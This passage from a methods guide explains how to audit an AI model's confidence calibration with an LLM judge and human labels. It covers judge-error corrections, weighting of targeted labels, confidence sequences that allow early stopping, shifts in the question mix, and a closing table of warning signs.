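*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* gives an interval that includes this uncertainty. Let r be the share of N answers that the judge accepts, m the corrected accuracy, and a and b the rates at which the judge accepts wrong and right answers, estimated from n₀ wrong and n₁ right labeled answers. Then

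variance = [ r(1 − r)/N + (1 − m)² × a(1 − a)/n₀ + m² × b(1 − b)/n₁ ] / (b − a)²

Running the judge on more answers shrinks only the first term, which is less than 3% of the total here. With the paper's adjustments for small samples, the interval is 75% to 96%. This includes the stated 95%, so a tester who relied on the corrected figure would have to withdraw the verdict that the human labels had established.

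The weighted prediction-powered estimate gives an interval of about 79% to 90%. This leaves the verdict unchanged, but the interval is hardly narrower than the 78% to 90% from the human labels alone. Pooling the wrong answers from all three bins would give 46 cases for measuring specificity, but this is valid only if the judge is equally likely to reject a wrong answer at every confidence level.

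### Where to spend the next 100 labels

The tester can collect 100 more labels. The table shows the intervals to expect if each group's share of right answers stays the same.

| Next 100 labels | 95% bin | 80% bin | 50% bin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% to 90% | 57% to 80% | 30% to 70% |
| In proportion to bin size (60, 30 and 10) | 79% to 89% | 60% to 78% | 33% to 67% |
| All in the 80% bin | 78% to 90% | 62% to 77% | 30% to 70% |
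| All on top-bin answers the judge rejects | 80% to 90% | 57% to 80% | 30% to 70% |

The audit has already reached a conclusion about the top bin, and 100 labels are too few to show that the bottom bin is calibrated within 5 points. Those labels are most likely to give a conclusive result in the middle bin. If that bin's true accuracy is 70%, a fresh sample of 160 labels would detect the miscalibration about 85% of the time, compared with about 64% for a sample of 90.

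Labeling more of the answers the judge rejected would find many wrong answers, but it would give no new information about the wrong answers among the 5,340 it accepted. In the first sample, 9 of the 13 rejected answers were wrong, so 100 more would contain about 69 wrong answers, compared with 15 in a random sample of 100 from the bin.

If used carelessly, these labels would also distort the estimates. About 31 of the 100 answers would be right, bringing the total to 133 out of 220, so accuracy in the bin would appear to be 60%. The judge would appear to have rejected 78 of 87 wrong answers, a specificity of 90% instead of 50%.

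The remedy is to weight each label by the number of answers it represents. The tester has now labeled 107 of the 5,340 accepted answers, so each one stands for about 49.9. Each of the 113 labeled rejections stands for 660 / 113, or about 5.8. The estimated number of right answers is

98 × 49.9 + 35 × 5.84 ≈ 5,095

which is 85% of 6,000. The same weights bring the judge's specificity back to 50%. Weights are also necessary across bins. If all 100 new labels go to the middle bin, about 224 of the 300 labeled answers will be right, or 75%, but weighting each bin by its size gives the correct overall estimate of 77%.

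Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, give a general version for when each answer has its own probability π of receiving a label:

accuracy = (1/N) × Σ [ verdict + (gold label − verdict) / π, if labeled ]

An unlabeled answer contributes only the judge's verdict. A labeled answer also contributes a correction, weighted by 1/π, where π is the answer's probability of being labeled, so each answer's correction counts exactly once on average. The estimate is therefore unbiased whatever errors the judge makes, as long as every answer has some chance of being labeled. The usual strategy is to set π high where the judge is uncertain and low where it is confident.

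A low π can make the accuracy estimate unstable when the judge is confidently wrong. If an accepted answer with a 1% chance of being labeled is labeled and found wrong, it counts as 100 wrong answers and lowers the estimated accuracy of the 6,000 accepted answers by 1.7 points. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) warns that poor uncertainty scores can make the intervals from targeted labeling very wide.

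Published savings vary. Zrnic and Candès saved over 80% of the labels that classical methods needed in one of their experiments. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) reports average savings of 22.9% compared with random sampling. Its method approximates Neyman allocation, which gives each group a number of labels proportional to the group's size times the standard deviation of its outcomes. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found that simple random sampling sometimes beat their more elaborate rules.

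In this example, targeting the new labels hardly helps. The estimate of the top bin's accuracy that combines labels and verdicts has a standard error of 2.8 points. Another 100 labels drawn at random from the bin would reduce it to about 2.0. The best split, which puts about a quarter of the new labels on rejected answers, would also reduce it to about 2.0. Putting all 100 on rejected answers would reduce it only to 2.4.

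### Looking at the results while labeling

The middle bin's interval includes 80% by only a tenth of a percentage point. Labeling ten more answers at a time and recalculating until the interval excludes 80% would make the result unreliable. A 95% interval has a 5% chance of missing the true accuracy at one sample size chosen in advance, and each extra check adds another chance of excluding 80% when it is the true accuracy. For roughly normal data, five equally spaced checks raise this false-alarm rate from 5% to 14%, and twenty raise it to 25%.

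This increase continues for as long as labels are added. The observed accuracy gets closer to the true accuracy, but it will still eventually differ from it by more than 1.96 standard errors. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) notes that a tester who can collect data forever is certain to get a false alarm, and in its simulations the false alarm rate was more than double the intended rate within 10,000 observations. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) says scientific articles rarely report this kind of stopping, so readers can't detect it from the data.

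One solution is to decide in advance how many times to look at the results and when, and to use a stricter threshold at each look. *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (2023) describes this as the standard approach in clinical trials. The alternative is a confidence sequence, a series of intervals with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. The tester can then look after every label and stop at any time.

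One way to construct a confidence sequence is to imagine betting against each possible accuracy m. The bettor starts with $1 and, before each label, chooses a stake λ. If the bet is that the true accuracy is below m, each label multiplies the bettor's money by

1 + λ × (m − y)

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If m is the true accuracy, the average multiplier is exactly 1, so the bet is fair. By a result called Ville's inequality, the chance that a fair bettor who can't go into debt ever turns $1 into $40 is at most 1 in 40. A second bettor wagers that the accuracy is above m. The tester rules out m if either one reaches $40, which gives a total risk of at most 5%. The confidence sequence consists of the values not yet ruled out.

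To test the stated 95%, suppose the tester fixed λ at 2 before labeling. Each right answer multiplies the money by 0.9 and each wrong one by 2.9. After 102 right answers and 18 wrong ones, the bettor has

0.9¹⁰² × 2.9¹⁸ ≈ $4,500

This is far above $40. At a true accuracy of 85%, about 53 labels would have been enough on average, so the tester could have skipped more than half of the labels in this bin.

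For the middle bin, with λ fixed at 0.6, the multipliers are 0.88 and 1.48, and the bettor has about $5.40 after 60 labels. If the true accuracy is 70%, reaching $40 should take about 70 more labels, which fits within the next 100. But this works only if the tester chose λ before seeing the first 60 labels. Otherwise the tester has to start again from $1 and would need about 130 new labels.

The number of extra checks this flexibility requires varies by dataset. Lin and colleagues measured how many expert checks it took to estimate the share of wrong labels in four datasets to within 2 percentage points. On ImageNet photographs with corrected labels, their confidence sequence needed a median of 1,394 checks, compared with 748 for a textbook interval with a fixed sample size. On wildlife records from Kenya, it needed 603, compared with 1,481, because the method also predicted which labels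 were wrong and used those predictions to choose which records to check. An older confidence sequence without these features needed 4,021.

Targeted labeling and early stopping can interfere with each other. A stake must be small enough that no single label can put the bettor into debt, so a label with a large weight forces every stake to be small. Zhou and colleagues show that Neyman allocation runs into this problem because it rarely labels answers on which the judge is confident, which gives those labels large weights. In their experiments, it needed more labels as the judge's accuracy rose from 93.3% to 99.9%. Their own method gives such answers a minimum chance of being labeled, based on how far the outcome could fall below the judge's prediction. It needed fewer labels overall than the alternatives they tested.

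Similar methods can test calibration itself. Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*, developed tests for weather forecasts that remain valid no matter when the tester stops, and found them competitive with conventional tests at detecting miscalibration.

### When the questions change

These verdicts apply to the mix of questions that people labeled. Suppose 96 of the 120 labeled answers in the top bin concerned everyday facts, of which 86 were right, and 24 concerned law, of which 16 were right. Some months later, half of the assistant's 95%-confidence answers are about law. If the model and its accuracy on each subject stay the same, accuracy in the bin falls from 85% to about 78%.

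The tester can reuse the old labels by weighting each subject by its new share. But half of the estimate then depends on 24 labels, and the interval widens to about 68% to 88%. Weighting can't help with a subject that has no labels. If such a subject made up 30% of the bin and accuracy on the rest stayed at 85%, overall accuracy could be anywhere from about 60% to 90%, even before accounting for sampling error.

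A judge helps only if its error rates stay the same. If they do, the judge in the example would accept about 86% of the new mixture. The standard correction would recover the true 78%, while the plain prediction-powered estimate, which subtracts the old average error of 4 points, would give 82%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* assumes constant error rates because testers typically use the same judge and prompt throughout. That assumption seems doubtful when the subject changes, since a judge may be much less accurate on law than on everyday facts.

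The tester can look for such changes without new labels by comparing the mix of subjects, the spread of confidence scores and the judge's acceptance rate in each bin with their earlier values. A fall in acceptance from 89% to 86% would be clear in a few thousand answers, but it wouldn't show whether the model had become less accurate or the judge stricter. To find out which, the tester needs new human labels for a small random sample of answers.

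### Warning signs

| Warning sign | Check | Claim it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| The interval extends beyond the tolerance | Compare both ends with the stated confidence | The model is calibrated to within 5 points |
| Only a few wrong answers support the judge's specificity | Recalculate accuracy at both ends of the specificity interval | The corrected accuracy is precise |
| The judge misses more mistakes at high confidence | Compare its specificity in each bin | One correction works for every bin |
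| The tester labeled some kinds of answer more often | Weight each label by the number of answers it represents | The raw share of right answers is the accuracy |
| The tester looked at results before deciding when to stop | Ask for the stopping rule, or use a confidence sequence | The 95% interval has its stated reliability |
| The labels come from the tested model or a close relative | Have people label a random sample | The model is calibrated |
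| Experts dispute some of the gold labels | Have a second expert review the most confident mistakes | The size of the overconfidence is known |
| The questions or the model have changed since labeling | Compare the mixture of questions and label a new sample | The old verdict applies to current answers |
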